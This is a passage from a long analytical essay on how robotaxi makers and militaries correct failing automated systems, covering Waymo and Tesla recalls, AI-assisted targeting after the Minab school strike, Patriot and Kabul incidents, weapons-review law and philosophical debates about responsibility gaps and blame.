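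| May 18 | Seven drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. | It restricted freeway driving again the next day, then updated the software in June. |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight entered closed freeway lanes. | It tightened the operating limits on November 6 to keep cars away from closed lanes. |
| November 9 | Three entered lanes that cones marked as closed. | It stopped freeway service nationwide, after California had banned it there, and filed another recall. |

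The first 13 entries led to a recall of 3,871 vehicles in June. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the May entries to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second fault resembles the school-bus fault, since the software prioritised a sensible aim over a more important one.

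Elliot Slade, a passenger in San Francisco, described one such mistake that month in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. He said the robotaxi sped up despite construction signs and lights, with police in the distance, and that he thought he was going to die. The car eventually left the freeway.

The June software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. It began installing the software on June 16, resumed freeway service on June 25, and finished updating the fleet on June 29.

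Over 40 days that autumn, another 11 cars entered closed lanes, compared with 13 over 38 days that spring. The fleet had grown, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, so these counts don't show whether the rate had changed. The last three cars entered closed lanes three days after Waymo tightened its limits, according to *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a Reuters report carried by Boursorama.

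At least 15 of the 24 entries are from just three days, as one might expect of cars that share the same faults. A quick response is valuable because the seventh car may err only hours after the first.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on November 11. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The DMV noted that the latest incidents had followed an earlier restriction and corrective action. It also cited a car that tried to pass police during a traffic break, in which officers weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*). The software had apparently failed to interpret the officers' intent.

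To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles safely. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) does not give a number of miles or error-free encounters that would be enough. Waymo can still drive on California's other streets, and it said it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

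Waymo filed its second freeway recall on November 19, covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. Waymo was still working on the final remedy on November 30, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In the meantime, the cars stay off freeways.

### Hand signals and flooded roads

Waymo filed another recall that day, over police hand signals. On May 8 a robotaxi had stopped at a junction when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). The software seems to have stopped acting on the officer's instruction once the officer was out of sight, whereas a person would normally remember it.

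The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo began installing a correction in mid-September and finished on November 6. The rollout was much slower than the school-bus hotfix, even though this fault had caused a collision. AutoSpies attributes some of the delay in filing the recall to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should respond to people directing traffic.

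Waymo limited where and when its cars could drive before it had fixed how they handled flooded roads. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. Waymo imposed the restrictions that same day, according to NHTSA, and its safety board decided on a recall four days later.

The April restrictions did not stop Waymo's cars from entering flooded streets, and the company paused service in Georgia and Texas in May as a result, CBS News reports. The restrictions applied only to higher-speed roads at elevated risk of flooding, so the cars may have entered streets that were not covered, or the water may have risen where Waymo did not expect it. In a letter of May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still in development and told Waymo to file an amended report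 describing it.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

The remedy in Tesla's Autopilot recall of December 2023 had to change how drivers behaved. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which relies on the driver to watch the road. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021, after Teslas using it had hit stationary emergency vehicles, and concluded that it did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but recalled more than two million cars. It sent them software with more prominent warnings and more checks on whether drivers were paying attention.

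In April 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Tesla's software remedy was adequate. The agency had learned of crashes in cars with the new software, and counted 20 in a letter to Tesla the following month. It was also concerned that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and let drivers easily reverse it. The query was still open in 2025, and its later status is unconfirmed. NHTSA later opened a similar query into Waymo's school-bus recall.

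The new warnings did not prevent those 20 crashes, but they may have prevented others. To find out, NHTSA would need to compare crash rates before and after the update, allowing for how much people used Autopilot and on which roads. The cause of each crash is also harder to establish than with a robotaxi, because engineers can replay a robotaxi's sensor data through new software but have no similar way to test whether a louder warning would have made a distracted driver look up.

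### The case for Waymo's corrections

Waymo reported no collisions in either the school-bus or the closed-lane cases. Its monitoring detected the first known school-bus failure within weeks of the faulty release, and every car had a correction eight weeks later. Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the seven freeway entries on May 18, and all its cars had new software six weeks later. A carmaker that had to call thousands of private owners into garages could hardly have corrected its cars as quickly.

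The school-bus violations caused no collisions, plausibly because the fault affected the decision to move and other parts of the system could still limit the danger. Waymo points out that its sensors kept working while its cars drove past buses, so the cars could still detect a child and brake. But this left little margin for safety in at least one Austin case, in which a robotaxi drove on while a student was crossing the street.

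The lack of collisions in 24 entries onto closed freeways is only limited evidence of safety. By the same rule of three used for fatal crashes, the risk of a collision could still be as high as about one in eight per entry. The true risk may be far lower, but a worker in a closed lane has good reason not to expect a car. The rule also assumes that the entries were independent, but many involved the same closure, so the evidence is weaker than 24 independent entries would provide.

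Waymo has called for more discussion of how recall procedures should apply to driving software that companies can keep updating, according to Ecolo Auto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires*. Waymo has a point, because a recall traditionally fixes a defective part once, while a fleet may receive a software correction before the recall paperwork and several more releases after it. But frequent updates are also a reason to check a fix for longer, since a later release could undo it.

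### Regressions and incomplete fixes

The times in this table run from the first known incident unless stated otherwise.

| Recall | Cause | Kind of change | Time to release | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | New predictions triggered an older rule about blocking priority vehicles | Hotfix that changed the priorities | 6 weeks to the first cars, 8 to all | Violations continued; NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 |
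| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Cars slowed for deep water but did not stop | Narrower operating limits and new maps | Same day | Cars entered flooded streets in May; final remedy still in development that month |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | Cars missed closures or gave other hazards priority | Temporary limits, then new software | 4 weeks from the May entries to the first cars, 6 to all | 11 more entries from October 1 to November 9 |
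| Freeway lanes, November 2026 | Cars failed to recognise and avoid closed lanes | Narrower limits, then no freeways | About 5 weeks to the first limits | Three entries after the first limits; no final remedy by November 30 |
| Hand signals, November 2026 | A car moved off after losing sight of an officer | New software | 4 months to the first cars, 6 to all | No repeat reported by late November |
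| Tesla Autopilot, December 2023 | Too little to keep drivers attentive | More warnings and checks | About 28 months from investigation to recall | 20 crashes in updated cars; NHTSA opened a query in April 2024 |

Only the original school-bus fault was clearly introduced by a software update, since Waymo says the behaviour first appeared with the August 2025 release. The flooded-road fault and the spring freeway entries look more like situations the software had never handled properly. In its recall reports, Waymo traces both to systems dating back to March 2022, while the school-bus recall covers only software from August to November 2025.

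Some of the fixes were incomplete. Waymo's measures after the April freeway entries did not prevent cars from driving between cones in May, and its November 6 limits failed within three days. The school-bus hotfix may have resolved the conflict between the two aims, but the remote worker's mistake showed that there was at least one other way for a car to pass a stopped bus. NHTSA opened a query because it suspects that Tesla's remedy was also incomplete, but the query does not establish that it was.

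Public records don't show why most of the later school-bus violations happened, or why cars began entering closed freeway lanes again in October. The June software may never have covered those closures, or a later release may have undone part of the fix. The cars may also have met more closures after Waymo expanded its service in California in August (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). The problem may also have been partly in newer cars. The autumn entries involved both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system (Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026), while the June recall covered only the fifth.

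To narrow this down for the fifth-generation cars, Waymo could replay the October recordings through the June software. If the June version stays out of a lane that the October version entered, the fault is a regression. If both versions enter it, the June fix was incomplete. The replay would become unreliable after the two versions first differed, but Waymo's engineers would need to see only that first difference.

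## Correcting targeting systems after a wrong strike

Waymo's corrections were often incomplete, but its engineers could replay each mistake, and the company had to explain its recalls to NHTSA in public. An armed force that has struck the wrong building may be unable to replay the mistake and may not have to explain its correction publicly.

### What correction needs and war removes

| What correction needs | After a robotaxi's mistake | After a wrong strike |
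|---|---|---|
| Knowing that an error happened | Sensor logs, passengers and police reveal it. | The attacker may never learn who was in the building. |
| An account of why | Engineers replay the recorded data. | Nobody may have logged what the software contributed. |
| A public filing | The company files a recall report. | The military decides what to publish, and when. |
| An outside inspector | NHTSA and the NTSB investigate. | The military mostly investigates itself. |
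| Stable conditions | The cars return to similar streets. | The next war may be in another country, against an enemy who adapts. |

The Minab school strike went through only part of the US military's standard review, according to a CNN report cited in the Libertarian Institute's *CENTCOM ‘Locked Down’ Investigation Into Strikes on Iranian School* (2026). That part checks only whether the missiles hit and destroyed the intended target. The school was the intended target, so the strike succeeded by that measure. The military opened a separate inquiry into Minab, but it might never hear about a similar mistake in a remote village.

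Outsiders can struggle to report civilian casualties. After the American attack on Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send documents on casualties to US Southern Command and learned that the command had no way of handling them, according to The Intercept (2026).

Even when the military accepts that it killed a civilian, it may not know what part software played. It accepted that it killed the student Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq in 2024, but didn't know whether software had played a part. Airwars reports that the military's letter of condolence to his family didn't describe the circumstances of the strike. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now puts a standard label on intelligence products that AI has generated. If that label stayed with a target through to the strike record, investigators could check whether AI-generated intelligence was used.

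A public account can take a long time. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quoted Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, as saying in May that the Minab investigation was "coming to an end." Six months later, the Pentagon had still not published the causes. The military has reason to keep some details secret, since an enemy who knew exactly how Maven checks for schools could disguise a missile launcher as a school. But it could still show its findings to an inspector with a security clearance.

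The Government Accountability Office, which inspects federal programs for Congress, published a review of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects in October 2026. Three of the 10 officials surveyed didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Without monitoring, a failed correction could go unnoticed. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and 10 is too few to represent the rest.

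Rare errors also make it hard to show that a fix works. Suppose the school in Minab was the only mislabelled school among the roughly 13,000 targets that American forces struck in the first 38 days of the war, although there may have been others. By the rule of three, the military would need about 39,000 strikes, or three such campaigns, without a repeat to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. Someone would also have to find out what each strike had really hit.

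### Data, software, procedure or haste

The Pentagon's 2012 rules on autonomous weapons listed causes of failure including human error, poor interaction between people and machines, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks, according to FAS, an American research group. At Minab, the published evidence suggests four possible faults, each with its own remedy.

| Fault | What went wrong at Minab | Remedy |
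|---|---|---|
| Data | The official record still listed a military site. | Recheck old records and connect the databases. |
| Software | Maven reportedly didn't flag the stale record. | Add a check and test it. |
| Procedure | Commanders could approve a target despite a warning about old data. | Block approval until a named person resolves the warning. |
| Haste | Leaders wanted an overwhelming attack on the first day. | Strike fewer targets at first, or start later. |

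Correcting only one fault may achieve little. Staff could fix the Minab record and leave hundreds of other old records unchanged. A new warning in Maven wouldn't help if commanders ignored it, as CNN's sources say they ignored earlier ones. Extra time wouldn't help either if analysts used it to reread the same database.

Armed forces may also prefer easier remedies, such as buying a software update, which doesn't require a general to admit that the timetable was wrong.

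### What changed after Minab

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to disqualify it. The Los Angeles Times attributes this to one unnamed person familiar with the matter, who also said the functions had already caught some anomalies.

A further Bloomberg report in September, summarized in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, described broader changes. Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had reportedly made dozens of adjustments to the program. Maven can now help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. Centcom has added more public information about where civilians are and tightened its procedures for rechecking planned targets before a strike. The Los Angeles Times article also came from Bloomberg, so the two accounts don't independently confirm each other.

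Nobody has published evidence of how well the new checks work. They caught "some anomalies," but that doesn't show how many they missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and the software flags eight of them along with 10% of the 990 correct ones. Staff then have 107 warnings to examine, of which 99 are false alarms. At two hours each, that is 214 hours of work, or about nine analysts working around the clock for a day. Two wrong targets would still get through without a warning, and tired staff might approve several of the eight that were flagged.

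Examiners could test the new version by running the prewar target list through it to see whether it flags the school in Minab. They would also need to include outdated records that Palantir's engineers hadn't seen, since the engineers knew about Minab when they designed the checks, and a pass on that case alone wouldn't show much about whether the system catches other errors.

Maven also can't correct the military's official databases. Straight Arrow News names two that supplied the old intelligence, the Modernized Integrated Database and its intended replacement, MARS, which uses AI. If Maven flags a wrong record and nobody corrects it in the database, other programs and planners can still use it.

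Some defence officials privately believe that the chance of another strike like Minab is still high, according to the Bloomberg report relayed by 72news.ru. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that introducing Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The rise in civilian deaths doesn't show that the software caused it, since the US has also fought a much larger war. But the military would need better evidence to claim that more AI makes civilians safer.

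### The Patriot accidents of 2003

The public knows much more about how the Patriot air-defence system came to shoot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot uses radar to detect aircraft and missiles, and can fire at them automatically.

On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have shown that it was friendly, had probably failed. The battery was also waiting for communications equipment from the US, so its crew couldn't easily check with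 headquarters.

The crew had about a minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had practised recognising generic threats more than false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane when it changed course.

Ten days later, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. American investigators found that the system had mistaken this plane for a ballistic missile, so tightening the criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have saved the pilot.

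The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its own review in 2005. It found that the identification system had performed poorly, a problem the military already knew about from training exercises but had not fixed. It also found that Patriot batteries and other radars shared too little information about what they were tracking.

The board's broadest criticism was that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, which never came. Patriot batteries dealt with nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose every flight passed a battery and the software mistook one in 10,000 for a missile. It would then report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the missiles it reported would be friendly planes. Software with the same error rate would be much safer in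 a war with hundreds of real missiles and few friendly flights.

The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. The Army later released software intended to distinguish aircraft from missiles more reliably, and the US and its allies have been moving to a newer identification signal. Training was harder to change, and in 2017 John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot crews after the accidents, was still warning that armed forces underestimate how much expertise it takes to supervise an automated weapon.

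### The Kabul strike and the civilian-harm programme

On August 29, 2021, an American drone crew followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours and then destroyed it, killing ten civilians. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff initially called it a "righteous strike". The Pentagon admitted its mistake on September 17, a week after a New York Times investigation showed that the driver was an aid worker. It might not have done so if the strike had happened in a district with no reporters.

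The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and recommended assigning someone to challenge the team's assumptions. He also wanted better checks for children, because a child was visible on video about two minutes before the launch.

In August 2022 the Pentagon published a plan to reduce civilian harm across all its operations. It later adopted a formal policy and hired about 166 people, according to Crootof. According to Allam (2026) in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, the plan called for mapping where civilians were in real time and analysing the risks more closely before an attack. It also included instructions to use AI tools to make strikes safer. About 200 people eventually worked on the programme, roughly 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

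Crootof argues that such work also makes an army more effective, because every missile fired at the wrong target is wasted. She cites research on special operations in Afghanistan, where missions succeeded more often as the rate of civilian harm fell. This counts against the idea that armies have to choose between protecting civilians and being effective, though it doesn't prove that protecting civilians caused the improvement.

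The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. People with direct knowledge told the Los Angeles Times that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that Centcom's team went from ten to one. Straight Arrow News reports that Centcom later refilled a few of the posts.

Cooper disputed what the Centcom figure implies. He said the other nine were still working to reduce civilian casualties but were now "integrated into other capacities", according to Spreading Justice's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths*. He also said dozens or even hundreds of people were involved in such work. That may be true, but a specialist with other duties has less time to question a target list. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site.

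Besides the cuts, officials involved in the investigation blamed a decision to leave the team out of planning. The team's reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, so commanders could skip one without breaking a rule. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year, but some of them may have a stake in defending it, and their claim is about overall harm rather than the strike on the school.

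A car company can reinstall an older version of its software within days, but an armed force that has dismissed its specialists has to recruit new ones and rebuild their working relationships with commanders. The plan is still available, but reviving it would require people who can object to a target.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires that the people who command and operate autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. It can be enough for a person to decide where, when and how to use a weapon, without approving every attack. The appropriate level may differ between a ship's defensive gun and a drone that hunts for vehicles.

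Michael Horowitz, whose experiments on automation bias appear above, presented the directive's 2023 revision for the Pentagon and said it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive most of this review "in cases of urgent military need". Breaking Defense also reported that the Pentagon had implied in a statement that no weapon had yet gone through the review, though later statements were more ambiguous.

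The rules on testing autonomous weapons are stricter than those for American robotaxis. Developers have to test a weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat it. If its software changes, or the weapon changes through machine learning, they have to test it again to confirm that its safety features still work. Waymo, by contrast, can update its cars without first showing NHTSA any test results.

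But the directive governs weapon systems, and Maven only recommends targets to people, so the retesting rule probably doesn't cover the dozens of changes made after Minab. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that can select targets and direct other weapons to attack them. That would still leave out software that only makes recommendations. CSIS also wants the US to experiment with autonomy sooner, so its proposal isn't a call for restraint. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest update.

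On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. The new version was still not public in late September, according to Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, which relays a Washington Post report. The 2023 text was therefore the latest public version at that point.

The Pentagon can rewrite this policy without a vote in Congress. A law would be harder to change. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's approval doesn't make them law.

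### Does an update make a new weapon?

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its Article 36 requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers reviewing a weapon ask, for example, whether soldiers can aim it at a specific military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering.

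The US never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. States don't have to publish their reviews, and only a minority are known to have a formal procedure, so outsiders can rarely tell what lawyers examined.

The treaty doesn't define "new". This seldom matters for a rifle, whose mechanism stays much the same for decades, but software can change every month. The ICRC's guidance on these reviews covers existing weapons that a state later modifies, but the state still has to decide which changes are important enough to review. A clearer font on the operator's screen presumably doesn't need a review. Retraining the part that identifies targets is much harder to dismiss, because the new version can sometimes fail to recognise ambulances that the old one recognised, and then the earlier legal review no longer describes the weapon.

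Opponents of frequent reviews reasonably argue that delay can endanger both soldiers and civilians. In Ukraine, both sides adapt their drones and jamming within weeks, so an army that waited months for its lawyers to review each change could lose soldiers. If engineers discover that a weapon mistakes ambulances for trucks, the dangerous version stays in use while the correction is reviewed, unless commanders stop using it.

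A memo that Hegseth signed on September 28, 2026, shows how the Pentagon has handled a similar question for weapons that shoot down drones. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a "material change" creates a new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. They should also finish legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. (Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" of this guidance in November, as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported.)

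The Pentagon's ban on repeat safety reviews applies only to systems with the same "configuration", according to its announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. It is unclear from the announcement whether a new software version counts as a new configuration. Engineers may need to test an update to find out whether it creates a new risk, so it would be circular to skip the test because no risk is apparent.

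A sensible compromise would be to test every update automatically and have lawyers review any that changes what the weapon can attack, where it can operate or how often it makes serious mistakes. Someone other than the manufacturer should set those thresholds, because a company that wants to deliver on time has an incentive to call its changes minor.

Weapons that keep learning after deployment are harder to fit into such a system, because each copy could gradually diverge from the version the lawyers approved. The simplest solution is to stop the learning before deployment and treat any retrained version as an update. Otherwise, reviewers would have to approve everything the weapon might learn, which nobody knows how to predict.

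Continued learning also needs accurate feedback. The damage assessment at Minab checked only whether the missiles had destroyed the intended target. A weapon that learned from assessments like that would treat the strike on the school as a success.

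## Who answers for a decision no person made

A car company can correct its software, and a military can correct its database, without anyone accepting blame for what went wrong. The people who were hurt, and the relatives of those who died, may still want to know who is responsible. Some philosophers think that sometimes nobody is responsible for a decision made by a machine.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

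Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people normally divide responsibility for a machine. The manufacturer describes what the machine will do, and whoever switches it on accepts responsibility for using it as described. Responsibility goes to whoever had control, so someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

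Machines that learn while in use don't fit this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which discovers that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a small child. Nobody programmed it to gallop or told it to. His argument has four steps:

1. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they sufficiently control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives.
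2. A learning machine changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. For some of its actions, therefore, neither has enough control to be responsible.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. A person who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom to charge instead:

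- **The programmer** may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. The more the weapon learns from experience, the less its programmer could have foreseen.
- **The commander** sent the weapon into battle but did not choose the target, and the commander's orders did not determine what it would do.
- **The machine** cannot suffer, so nothing anyone did to it would count as punishment.

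Sparrow adds that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks killing people when no one can be held responsible treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders don't control but are too young to bear full responsibility.

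Both arguments fit future machines better than present ones. Sparrow concedes that existing autonomous weapons are like artillery, where whoever fires accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. Matthias's argument depends mainly on machines that keep learning in use, whereas Waymo retrains its software and then releases a new version. But Matthias also argues that nobody can tell from a neural network's weights how it will behave, and this is true of today's robotaxis. Sparrow anticipated systems like Maven, pointing out that if a pilot relies on a computer to tell friend from enemy, someone still has to answer for the computer's part in the decision.

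### Replies to the argument

A common reply is that people answer for the risks they knowingly take, so responsibility doesn't require predicting the particular act. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash even though he couldn't predict whom he would hit. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge in a footnote, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a given lift will. But blame doesn't require such certainty. If a company knows that its cars misjudge one flooded road in 100 and still sends them out in a storm, it has done wrong, even if it can't predict which car will drive into the water.

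This reply works when the risk was unreasonable. Suppose instead that a company tests its cars thoroughly and expects three serious crashes a year where human drivers would have had 30. When one of those three crashes happens, there may be nobody to blame, but the same is true when a careful driver hits a child. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war. He objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible, and armed forces can partly avoid this problem by testing their weapons and recording who accepted which risks.

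The reply works less well when many people each take a small step that seems reasonable, as they did before Waymo's school-bus violations and perhaps before the Minab strike. Large organisations had this problem long before they used machine learning.

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone could accept responsibility for a machine's actions in advance, in exchange for the prestige of an office, even without any other connection to those actions. They thus challenge the premise that responsibility requires control. Their proposal works well for explanations, apologies and resignations, which a general who has accepted the role can offer, but less well for prison. Sparrow worried that an officer would suffer unfairly for something she couldn't control. The officer's agreement makes this fairer only if she was free to refuse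 and had the power to keep the weapon out of use.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* denies that the responsibility gap exists. It argues that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle and that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent idea, a machine that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. This is convincing for today's systems, which don't make genuine decisions. But child soldiers make genuine decisions without being fully responsible for them, so the idea is not obviously incoherent, and a future machine might fit it.

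The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the premise that nobody can punish a machine. Whether it is right depends on what punishment is for. If punishment is only meant to change behaviour, engineers can already do that by retraining the software. But if it is meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve, a robotaxi would have to be capable of deserving something, and there is no good reason to think it is.

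In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but thinks some are welcome, because people face tragic choices and machines could take over some of them. This is plausible when a car has only fatal options, which is very rare. The principle is dangerous in targeting, because a commander who would rather not feel responsible for a strike has a reason to let software choose it.

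### The driver who did nothing wrong

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. In "Moral Luck", an essay reproduced by Information Philosopher, Williams writes that the driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. The driver regrets both that the child died and that he killed the child. Williams called this feeling **agent-regret**. People will rightly try to comfort the driver, but they would have doubts about him if he recovered too easily. He may want to do something for the family.

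Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, questions whether agent-regret, which is so close to self-reproach, makes sense for a driver who was sober, attentive and travelling at a safe speed. But some people who have killed by accident insist on it. Wojtowicz, in *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, discusses "Patricia", who hit and killed a motorcyclist after the sun blinded her. She was upset when friends called it "just an accident", and she asked the state's attorney to lock her up. Wojtowicz suggests that her friends seemed to deny that she had done anything, whereas punishing her would at least have acknowledged that she had.

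When a driverless car kills a child through no one's fault, nobody is in the lorry driver's position, so the child's family may lose something. Wojtowicz describes an argument by Jordan MacKenzie and David Sussman that even a faultless driver should put up with resentment for the family's sake, which gives them someone to be angry with and perhaps later to forgive. The family can also be angry with a robotaxi company, but forgiving a company may not feel like forgiving a person.

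But a driverless car spares someone a terrible burden. Patricia, who carries that burden, spent time in a hospital's suicide unit and now rarely leaves her house. Wojtowicz also objects that MacKenzie and Sussman come too close to treating an innocent person as a wrongdoer. If he is right, being able to resent a human driver can't be a strong argument for having one.

The loss probably matters less to future conduct. A faultless driver has nothing to correct, and engineers can change a car's software whether or not anyone feels regret. Still, Williams thought agent-regret could extend to almost anything people cause through their intentional actions, so an engineer who had worked on the software might feel it too. That regret might make her push harder for a repair. A company could weaken that motive by telling its staff that the car had made the decision.

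### Four different responses to harm

| Response | What it does | Who can do it after a driverless car kills someone |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Makes a repeat less likely | Engineers |
| Punishment | Imposes a penalty for wrongdoing | A court, on a company or a person |
| Apology | Acknowledges the harm to the victims and accepts responsibility | People who can speak for the company |
| Amends | Repairs the harm as far as possible | The company or its insurer |

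None of these can replace the others. Correction does nothing for someone already hurt, and a fine may leave the software unchanged. Compensation can be paid without regret, since, as Williams noted, someone may agree to pay merely because it would be unfair for the victim to bear the cost. A car could play a recorded apology, but it would mean something only if people at the company stood behind it.

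### Experiments on blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. Participants rated each one's blame from 0 to 100. When only one had made a mistake, they put most of the blame on that one, whether human or machine. When both had, they blamed the human more.

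| Participants | Type of story | Extra blame for the human, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 786 online | Both fail to avoid a pedestrian | 16.9 |
| 382 online | The same | 17.5 |
| 389 online | Both fail to swerve away from five people towards one | 3.6 |
| 375 | Mock newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 2,000, representative of the US | Mock newspaper article | 2.6 |

Participants also blamed a machine less for the same mistake when a person was there to share the blame. In the second experiment, the machine's average blame rating was 76 when it drove alone and 60 when it had a human backup. This fits the idea of the moral crumple zone.

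Awad, Levine and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers, but the effect was only 2.6 points in the sample most like an American jury pool, which seems too small to decide many cases. Participants also knew the crashes were imaginary and heard no lawyers or witnesses.

Newer studies suggest that people can be harder on a machine that drives alone. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers for mistakes in the same situations, including situations that were harder for a machine. In three experiments with about 5,000 people, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) described crashes that were another driver's fault. Participants held the maker of a driverless car more liable than a human driver in the same position, apparently because they paid more attention to the driverless car and imagined how it might have avoided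 the crash. Robotaxi companies could therefore face lawsuits over crashes that other people caused.

People also want machines to be much safer than human drivers. In a 2019 survey of about 500 people in China, Liu and colleagues found that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe for the public to tolerate them. Waymo meets that standard for injury crashes, according to its own figures, but can't yet show that it does for deaths. Shariff and colleagues (2021) traced part of the demand to people's belief that they drive better than average, which makes a car as safe as the average driver seem less safe than driving themselves.

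### How the law fills the gap on the road

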